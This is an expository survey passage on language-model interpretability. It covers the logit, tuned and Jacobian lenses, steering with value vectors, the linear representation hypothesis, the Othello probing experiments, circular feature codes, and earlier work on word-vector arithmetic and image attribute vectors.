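If value vectors promote concepts, increasing their activation should change what the model writes. The researchers spent less than five minutes picking ten value vectors in GPT-2 whose top words included "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their activations at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten vectors drawn at random from those an automatic scorer rated as harmless lowered the share only to 52.7%, which suggests that choosing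 vectors by their meaning helped. Fixing a neuron's activation adds a multiple of its value vector to the residual stream, much like adding a steering vector.

### Weights as tables of words

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues extended this reading to all the weight matrices in a transformer's layers. Elhage and colleagues had already turned attention weights into tables of word pairs, but this was easiest for heads that read token embeddings directly. Dar and colleagues wanted such tables at every depth.

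Write a stream vector $x$ as a row, and let $E$ be the matrix that converts it into word scores, $\hat{x} = xE$. Choose a second matrix $E'$ that undoes the conversion, so that $EE' = I$. For the combined query-key matrix $W$ of a head and stream vectors $x$ and $y$ at two positions,

$$x\, W\, y^\top = \hat{x}\,\bigl(E'\, W\, E'^\top\bigr)\,\hat{y}^\top .$$

The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of words. The equation is exact, but it would hold even if people couldn't interpret any of the entries. The empirical claim is that people can make sense of the largest ones. In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced $E'$ with the transpose of $E$, because with an exact inverse, a short list of top words represented a vector poorly.

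Some of their evidence comes from heads they picked by hand from the 384 in a medium-sized GPT-2, where they found word pairs linked by gender, geography or spelling. Only about 5% of feed-forward neurons had keys and values that shared at least 15% of their top 100 words. A comparison between models is stronger evidence. They matched the layers of two BERT models, trained from different random starting points, by the similarity of their weights. When they first projected the weights into the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, whereas the matches looked random without the projection.

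The other experiments gave mixed results. After the group trained a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews, many of the weight changes projected to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The exceptions were the feed-forward values and the attention output matrices, even though these weights write directly to the stream and one would expect them to be the most readable. In another test, the researchers used the vocabulary to translate one model's activations for use in another model's film-review classifier. Accuracy was roughly 70% for three of 11 random seeds and no better than chance (50%) for the other eight.

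### Separate beginnings and a merger in 2022

| Work | Date and setting | Visible debt to the circuits program |
|---|---|---|
| *interpreting GPT* | 2020, a pseudonymous blogger | None |
| Geva and colleagues (2020) | December 2020, Tel Aviv University, the Allen Institute for AI and Cornell Tech | None |
| Geva and colleagues (2022) | March 2022, the Allen Institute for AI, Bar-Ilan University and an independent researcher | By October 2022, a citation of Elhage and colleagues for the image of an "information stream" |
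| Dar and colleagues | September 2022, Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI | The term "residual stream", the combined attention matrices, and the tables that they set out to extend |

The basic reading therefore doesn't depend on the circuits program. It had appeared in print twice before Elhage and colleagues published their framework in December 2021. The 2022 paper on concepts uses the program's kind of language when it describes its aim as "reverse-engineering" feed-forward layers, but its derivation relies only on the fact that layers add their outputs. It takes the vocabulary reading from the group's own earlier work.

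Dar and colleagues draw more heavily on the circuits program. They present their framework as unifying Elhage and colleagues' results with those of Geva and colleagues. They also appeal to the "residual stream view" to justify projecting attention outputs into the vocabulary, so their method takes the program's idea as a working hypothesis. They credit nostalgebraist with introducing that view and Elhage and colleagues with popularising it. The 2020 post by nostalgebraist does describe transformers as residual networks that refine a guess layer by layer, though it doesn't use the term "residual stream" or discuss how components pass information to one another.

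### Why the reading fails, and the tuned lens

The logit lens works much less well on some models than on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the top token was often just the input token.

A small example shows two ways the lens can misread an activation. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the vocabulary contains "cat", with unembedding vector (1, 0), and "dog", with (0, 1). A middle layer that favours "dog" might hold (0, 2), which the lens reads correctly. But it might instead store the same information rotated by a quarter turn, as (2, 0), for a later layer to rotate back, and the lens would then read "cat". The second error could occur if the later layers add (0, 3) on almost any text.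 An activation of (2, 0) would become (2, 3) and produce "dog", but the lens would again read "cat" because it leaves out what those layers add.

Belrose and colleagues found signs of both problems. The way activations vary drifts from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the end, and a few coordinates have very large variance in some layers but not in others. The lens also favoured certain words regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo, its average word frequencies differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

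Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer $\ell$ before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h) = \text{logit lens}(A_\ell\, h + b_\ell) .$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector $b_\ell$ can supply what later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model stays fixed. The predictions were much more accurate than those of the logit lens across the models tested. Corrections trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also transferred well to a chat model derived from it.

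The group, from EleutherAI, FAR AI and three universities, started from nostalgebraist's post and the older literature on residual networks as iterative refinement. They use the term "residual stream" and cite the 2020 circuits essay for the principle that researchers should test an interpretation by intervening on the network. They did so by removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens, and found that these tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

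### The Jacobian lens and verbalizable representations

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a weakness when the model reasons in steps. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", activations that represent "spider" predict the answer "8" well, so the lens could learn to read "8" from them before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way, and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens for seeing intermediate steps.

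Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from cause and effect. A small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these changes to a first approximation. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

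They then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Including later positions adds words the model might output at some point, and averaging over many contexts removes effects specific to one prompt. A high score for "spider" means that activations like this one generally make the model more likely to output "spider", now or later.

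On the spider prompt, "spider" appears at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each vocabulary word has its own J-lens direction. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

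Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap doesn't work just because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

The readable part of an activation is small. Combinations of a few J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Yet this part had most of the influence on what the model could report. In one experiment, researchers split representations of concepts into a J-lens component and a remainder, and asked the model to name something it was thinking of. Swapping the J-lens component for that of another concept put the new concept among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The researchers compare this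 to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once.

The method selects directions by their effect on output words, so some connection with speech is built in, as the researchers acknowledge. The results on silent reasoning are therefore more informative than those on verbal report. The method's readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Most of the tests used Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face blog, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

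This paper appeared on the circuits program's own publication site, but much of what it builds on came from elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a refinement of the logit lens, and they credit earlier work that used Jacobians to map subjects to related facts. Anthropic says in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the neuroscientific model inspired much of the work. The paper takes two ideas from the program. It treats the residual stream as a memory shared by all layers, and it uses superposition to describe the J-lens directions as a subset of a much larger collection of features. The key-value account has also moved closer to the program's language. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the values "feature vectors" and compares them with the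 learned directions of sparse autoencoders, a tool closely associated with the program.

### A readable word may have no effect

Like a probe, a lens can pick up information that the model isn't using for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asking it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, continue the passage, or check whether the passage changed language partway through. "Spanish" was readable with the lens in all cases.

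The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model named French as the language, and its choice of author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, but the swap consistently affected only naming the language and answering questions that required reasoning from it.

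A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must keep some track of their length. Yet no number appears in the lens, and swapping number directions doesn't move the line break. If the researchers ask how long the lines are, numbers appear and the same swap changes the answer. A lens reading alone therefore doesn't show that a model lacks some information, or that a word that appears is driving its behaviour.

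## Features as directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Probes, lenses and steering vectors all rely on the assumption that a property such as "Spanish" corresponds to a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way. Researchers use the name for claims of very different strength, so a result can refute one version without refuting another.

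### From some features to all of them

Here are four versions, from weakest to strongest:

1. Networks represent some features as directions.
2. They represent most features as directions.
3. They represent all features as directions.
4. They represent all features as directions, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

In symbols, the fourth version is

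$$h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. Suppose that "French" has the direction (1, 0), "formal" has (1, 1), and $b$ is zero. A text with strengths 3 and 2 then has the activation (5, 2). Making the text more formal moves the activation along (1, 1), whether or not the text is French.

The 2020 circuits essay claimed, without qualification, that features "correspond to directions", which looks like the third version of the hypothesis. The support Olah and colleagues gave was closer to the second version. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, they believed that neurons, or in some cases other directions, were typically understandable. They did not specify whether features add. By 2024, researchers at Anthropic had adopted the working hypothesis that they do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* starts from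 linear representation and superposition, and says that anyone who believes both would naturally try to split activations into sums of learned directions.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the labels "weak" (some features are linear) and "strong" (all features are) to a 2024 piece by Smith. One clear counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its supporters can always say that the counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. The survey therefore recommends that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. They should also specify whether they mean that a linear probe can decode the feature or that the model uses it, which takes an intervention to show. Much of the work Lee and colleagues reviewed cites the hypothesis mainly to justify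 a linear tool, and they warn that evidence about one layer or feature doesn't justify using the tool on another.

### Reading a feature and writing it

Even when a feature is linear, the best direction for detecting it may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the average activation for true statements differs from the average for false ones by (2, 1). Around each average, the activations have independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. Because the second axis is so noisy, a good probe should give it little weight. The best linear probe multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the noise covariance:

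$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1/9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

With equal numbers of true and false statements, this probe classifies about 84% of them correctly. A probe that points along the difference in means gets about 76%.

The difference in means is the natural choice for steering because adding it, (2, 1), to the activations of false statements moves their average onto the average for true ones. Adding the probe's direction, (2, 1/9), produces the full shift on the first axis but only a ninth of it on the second, so a later neuron that depends on the second coordinate would barely respond.

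Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the distinction a formal basis. They noted that people used "linear representation" in three senses: word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. Their theory connects the three at the last layer of the network, where a word's probability is proportional to $e^{h \cdot u}$, with $h$ the activation and $u$ the word's unembedding vector. It follows that

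$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) .$$

If "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and similar differences all point along one direction $r$, then $r$ is the direction for reading gender. How far $h$ extends along $r$ determines how strongly the model favours the female word of each pair.

A writing direction for gender must also change the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Suppose the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitalisation reading unchanged, so (1, −1) is the writing direction for gender.

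The link between reading and writing is an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual dot product has no special status here, because one can stretch or skew the space of activations and make the opposite change to the unembedding vectors without altering any probability. Park and colleagues propose using an inner product $r^\top M r'$ under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Multiplying a reading direction by $M$ then gives the writing direction. In the example,

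$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), as required.

To estimate $M$ for a real model, they take the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This assumes that knowing one concept of a randomly chosen word, such as its language, reveals little about a separable concept, such as its gender. They also set some free scaling factors to 1 without a principled reason. The formula resembles the one for the best probe, which uses the covariance of the noise in activations to turn a difference in means into a direction that reads a concept. Park and colleagues use the covariance of the unembedding vectors to do the reverse, turning a direction that reads a concept into one that writes it.

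They tested the theory on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. For 26 of them, held-out word pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, which they computed from word pairs alone, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female writing vector made "queen" the top prediction in place of "king", without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

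These probing and steering results are good evidence for the weak version at the last layer. The geometric evidence is less convincing. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, reports perpendicular concepts almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts none. Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The theory also doesn't cover the middle layers, where probes and steering vectors tend to work best.

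Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement, and a probe is a function that turns an activation into a number. Both are stored as lists of numbers, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. In the example of true and false statements, suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve every weight that multiplies it. The computation stays the same, but the difference in means becomes (4, 1), the best probe becomes (1, 1/9), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

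An attention head's scores stay the same if its queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix and its keys are given the compensating change. Yao and colleagues conclude from this that angles between queries aren't a property of the model. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no objection to comparing angles there.

### The Othello experiments

A small model trained on a board game provided an early test of whether looking for directions is useful. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer GPT model to continue transcripts of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flipping each other's. The model received only the sequence of moves, never the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate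 was still 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which was not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that any internal representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

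In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
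|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

The labels matter because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$ and white when $mt = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce the sign of their product, but a small nonlinear probe can.

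The linear probe for colour could still have detected which squares were empty. In Li and colleagues' data, about 47% of squares were occupied. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed its colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of the board, close to the error rate both groups measured.

To test whether the model uses this information, both groups edited its internal representation of the board and checked whether its predicted moves became legal in the edited position. Li and colleagues changed activations through repeated gradient steps using their nonlinear probe, while Nanda and colleagues added a vector at each layer. When a disc was flipped this second way, the model made an average of 0.10 errors in its set of legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. When a disc was erased, the averages were 0.02 for vector addition, 0.11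 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no edit.

A researcher who believes that features are directions has reason to look for a better description of a feature when a linear probe for it fails. Nanda and colleagues present their result as showing that the linear representation hypothesis has predictive power. It is less clear whether the hypothesis guided the discovery. They thank Olah in their acknowledgements for pointing out what the results implied for the hypothesis, which suggests that they made at least part of the connection afterwards. They also attribute the hypothesis to 2013 work on word vectors, not to the circuits program.

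They drew more clearly on the idea of the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, they could split a probe's reading by component and trace how the model computes that a square is empty. First-layer attention heads pass on which moves the players have made, and the vectors they write point largely opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Nanda co-wrote the 2021 framework that described the stream in these terms.

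One could also defend the hypothesis against almost any failed probe by relabelling the feature. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One could call the neuron a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A relabelling supports the hypothesis much less without independent evidence for the new labels. In Othello there is such evidence, since edits along these directions change the model's moves as expected and some attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

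*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to larger models, covering seven model families, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It presents what it describes as more direct evidence that models learn the board layout. This supports the existence of an internal board representation, but not necessarily a linear one.

### Circles and spirals

In the best-known counterexample, the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported these circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they searched for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped similar directions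 and examined the shapes that activations formed within each group.

A plane of activations might hold two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently. Dog breeds that each have their own direction would fail because only one is active at a time. A circle passes because each coordinate constrains the other.

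The circle suits arithmetic that wraps around. If Monday is at the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, they are about 51.4 degrees apart. Moving forward three days is then the same rotation from any starting day, including from Saturday to Tuesday. The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because it is 0.62 for both. Engels and colleagues report intervention experiments indicating that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months.

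A linear probe can still pick out any single day. In the example, only Monday has a first coordinate above 0.8. But no single steering vector moves every day to the next. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), which is well outside the circle, while Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). The circle therefore refutes the third version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, and the part of the fourth that depends on it. It doesn't refute the claim that features add.

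Engels and colleagues keep addition in their revised hypothesis:

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. They agree with defenders of the hypothesis that the circles are "linear" in the sense of occupying a low-dimensional flat subspace. Yao and colleagues likewise consider circular codes compatible with linearity, provided that the claim is about planes and not lines. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the hypothesis. A large enough subspace can contain any code at all, so the revised claim has content only if the subspaces are small and their contributions really do add.

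More curved shapes, or manifolds, followed in 2025. Lee and colleagues list spiral codes for the numbers that three language models use in two-digit addition, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. To see what a spiral can do, put the number $n$ at

$$(n,\ \cos 36^\circ n,\ \sin 36^\circ n) .$$

The first coordinate gives the number's size, and the other two give its last digit, because they repeat every ten steps. A researcher who probed only for size would find that it is well represented linearly and could miss the last digit. Spirals are evidence against the same version of the hypothesis as circles are, and the same reply is possible, since this spiral fits in a three-dimensional subspace.

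Researchers now disagree about whether the weekday circle is a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found that it respected a continuous notion of time, which suggests that points between two days also mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines another explanation, in which the surrounding text shifts the representations of all seven days together. A Tuesday that seems to lie partway to Wednesday would then have been moved by its context, not along the circle. To distinguish the two explanations, the study takes 32,799 passages that end in a weekday, replaces that word with each of the seven days, and compares the resulting activations. If the spokes description is right, the days are closer to seven directions in a shared space than to positions on a continuous curve, which would make them a milder exception to the hypothesis.

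### Codes that depend on magnitude

A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a single state forward. According to Lee and colleagues, Csordás and others found in 2024 that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, represent token position in concentric layers. In such a code, both the size and the direction of a vector carry information.

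Suppose a network stores two-letter strings, with (1, 0) for "a" and (0, 1) for "b". It multiplies the first letter's vector by 100 and the second's by 10, then adds them:

| String | Stored vector | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| bb | (0, 110) | b |
| ba | (10, 100) | a |
| ab | (100, 10) | b |
| aa | (110, 0) | a |

All four vectors lie on one straight line, in the order shown, and the second letter alternates along it. A linear probe can split the line at only one point, so it can't read the second letter. A later step could still recover that letter by identifying the first letter from the larger coordinate, subtracting the first letter's contribution, and using what remains.

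This refutes the strong version, even when revised to allow planes or larger subspaces, because the second letter has no subspace of its own. Defenders can fall back on the weak or "most" version, or restrict the claim to transformers. The evidence allows this restriction, since a result about GRUs doesn't show that transformers use such codes. But the hypothesis would then apply only to particular architectures, whereas the 2020 essay framed it as a claim about neural networks in general.

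### Why linear codes might arise

The simplest explanation for linear codes is that they are convenient, because a neuron's input weights can pick out any combination of linear features in one step. Nanda and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason and leave a full explanation to later work. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar idea, that networks tend to use information they can retrieve with little computation. They trace it to Henighan and Olah in 2023 and consider it largely speculative.

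Another explanation for linear representations is the way models are trained. The model's final step turns dot products into probabilities, so a concept that shifts the odds of many word pairs in the same way is easiest to express as a shared direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops a mathematical account of this kind. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, the argument is that next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent together push the model toward linear representations. The survey also describes an "all-or-none" theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, if one model has a given linear property, so does every other model that assigns the same probabilities to text.

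The training data matter too. In 2025, Merullo and others studied when a linear map can take a model from a subject to a related object. It worked for relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues single this out as work on when the hypothesis holds, but note that it is unclear whether frequency causes the linear code. The failures also count against any version of the hypothesis that includes all relations.

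None of these explanations accounts for where linear codes appear. The mathematical arguments about word probabilities apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually give the clearest results in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear codes in their survey were most often at the last layer, where the theory implies that codes should be linear.

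## Linear directions before and outside the circuits program

As Nanda and colleagues acknowledged, the linear representation hypothesis goes back to work on word vectors from 2013, well before the circuits program. Later, researchers studying words, faces and image classifiers found directions for concepts, measured with them, moved along them and removed them. They also found many of the ways these directions can mislead.

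### Word-vector arithmetic

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks on about 6 billion words of Google News. One network, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts the words around it. Training gives each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence.

The group tested these vectors with analogy questions. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed

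$$x = v_{\text{biggest}} - v_{\text{big}} + v_{\text{small}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $x$. The test had 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact word counted as correct. The best model, a skip-gram network with 1,000-dimensional vectors, answered 65.6% of them correctly. Using the average of ten example pairs to define a relation, instead of one pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

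This score makes the arithmetic look more exact than it is, because the search excludes the words in the question. Suppose "king" is at (4, 1), "queen" is at (4, −1), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, −0.5). Adding this step to "king" gives (4, 0.5), which is closer to "king" than to "queen". The search returns "queen" only because it excludes "king". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that the closest word is often the one the arithmetic started from.

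*Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the analogy equation from word statistics, but only up to error terms. For "king" and "queen", the errors depend partly on how well the pair "man, queen" can stand in for the pair "woman, king". Word frequency is another problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2017 study by Mimno and Thompson as finding that frequency shapes the geometry of word vectors more than meaning does. If the words on one side of a comparison are much more common than those on the other, the resulting direction may partly measure frequency.

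### The gender direction and its removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a direction to edit a representation. They started with 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News and ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". The vector differences within the pairs were not parallel, partly because words have other meanings, as when a law "grandfathers" an old building. But one direction $g$, the first principal component, explained most of the variation among the ten differences.

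For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", the group subtracted the part along $g$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert} .$$

If $g$ is (1, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8) and the rescaling gives (0, 1). Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component.

To measure the effect, the group generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least half of the workers judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The vectors' score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0, so the edit did little other damage. The vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before the edit and "physician" after it.

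This procedure has much in common with later work on language models. The researchers chose a concept, estimated its direction from contrasting examples, changed the vectors along that direction and checked for side effects. The main difference is that they edited a fixed table of word vectors rather than a running model.

### Smile vectors in image generators

Image generators of this period turned a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained one on 202,599 photographs of faces. Each photograph had 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses", which they did not use in training. For each label, they subtracted the average latent vector of the faces without the attribute from the average of those with it. Adding the result to another face's latent vector produced a picture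 of that face with the attribute, such as glasses or a fringe.

Larsen and colleagues said the word-vector results of Mikolov and others inspired their work. Their evidence for the arithmetic was a set of example pictures, and they warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into this problem with smiles. He had set up an online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them, and removing a smile also made the face look more male. The cause was the mix of faces in the dataset:

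| | Male | Not male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Men make up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. Let $s$ be the true effect of smiling on the latent vector and $m$ the step from the average female face to the average male face. If the two effects add, the difference in means is

$$s + (0.35 - 0.48)\,m = s - 0.13\,m .$$

Subtracting this vector removes the smile and adds $0.13\,m$. White fixed the bias by duplicating images until the groups had the same balance of men and women, which makes the second term zero.

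Subtracting a vector for "blurry" sharpened pictures but also brightened them, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. White then made a new vector without human labels, by applying a blur filter to a large set of images and comparing the blurred copies with the originals. Because the two sets differed only in blur, subtracting the new vector sharpened pictures without brightening them. Researchers who build steering vectors from pairs of nearly identical prompts rely on the same reasoning.

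White also used attribute vectors to detect attributes. The dot product of a face's latent vector with the smile vector gives a score, and a cutoff on that score classifies the face as smiling or not. This classifier was 87% accurate in one type of generator and 68% in another, while always guessing "not smiling" would be right about 52% of the time.

### Random directions and single neurons

Researchers had mostly studied image classifiers one neuron at a time, by collecting the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same with random directions. They looked for the images with the largest $v \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $v$ is a direction. When $v$ is a single coordinate direction, this is the usual test of one neuron.

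Szegedy and colleagues ran the comparison on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. One random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual neurons, holds most of the information about meaning.

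The group judged the images by eye and gave no score for this claim. The test is also lenient because it uses only the most extreme images, and they acknowledged that it doesn't explain what happens on the rest. But a later study, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that single neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. The 2013 experiment gave researchers a reason to look beyond neurons, but it is poor evidence that any direction is as meaningful as another. The circuits program instead held that particular directions are meaningful and that many of them are single neurons.

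### Linear probes and their baselines

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples, whereas Szegedy and colleagues picked directions at random. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations and kept the network fixed, so the measurement couldn't affect it.

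In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, the probe after the first block misclassified 94% of test images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the last block. Later layers can't add information about the image, since they receive it only through earlier layers, but they can put it into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as a page of code. The two hold the same information, but a person could recognise the lion only in the photograph.

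They also found early evidence that an accurate probe doesn't show that the network learned to represent a property. In a small digit classifier that had not yet been trained, random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also memorise its training examples when a layer is very large. The early layers of one network in the study had a few million numbers each, so the researchers gave the probes only a random subset of them.

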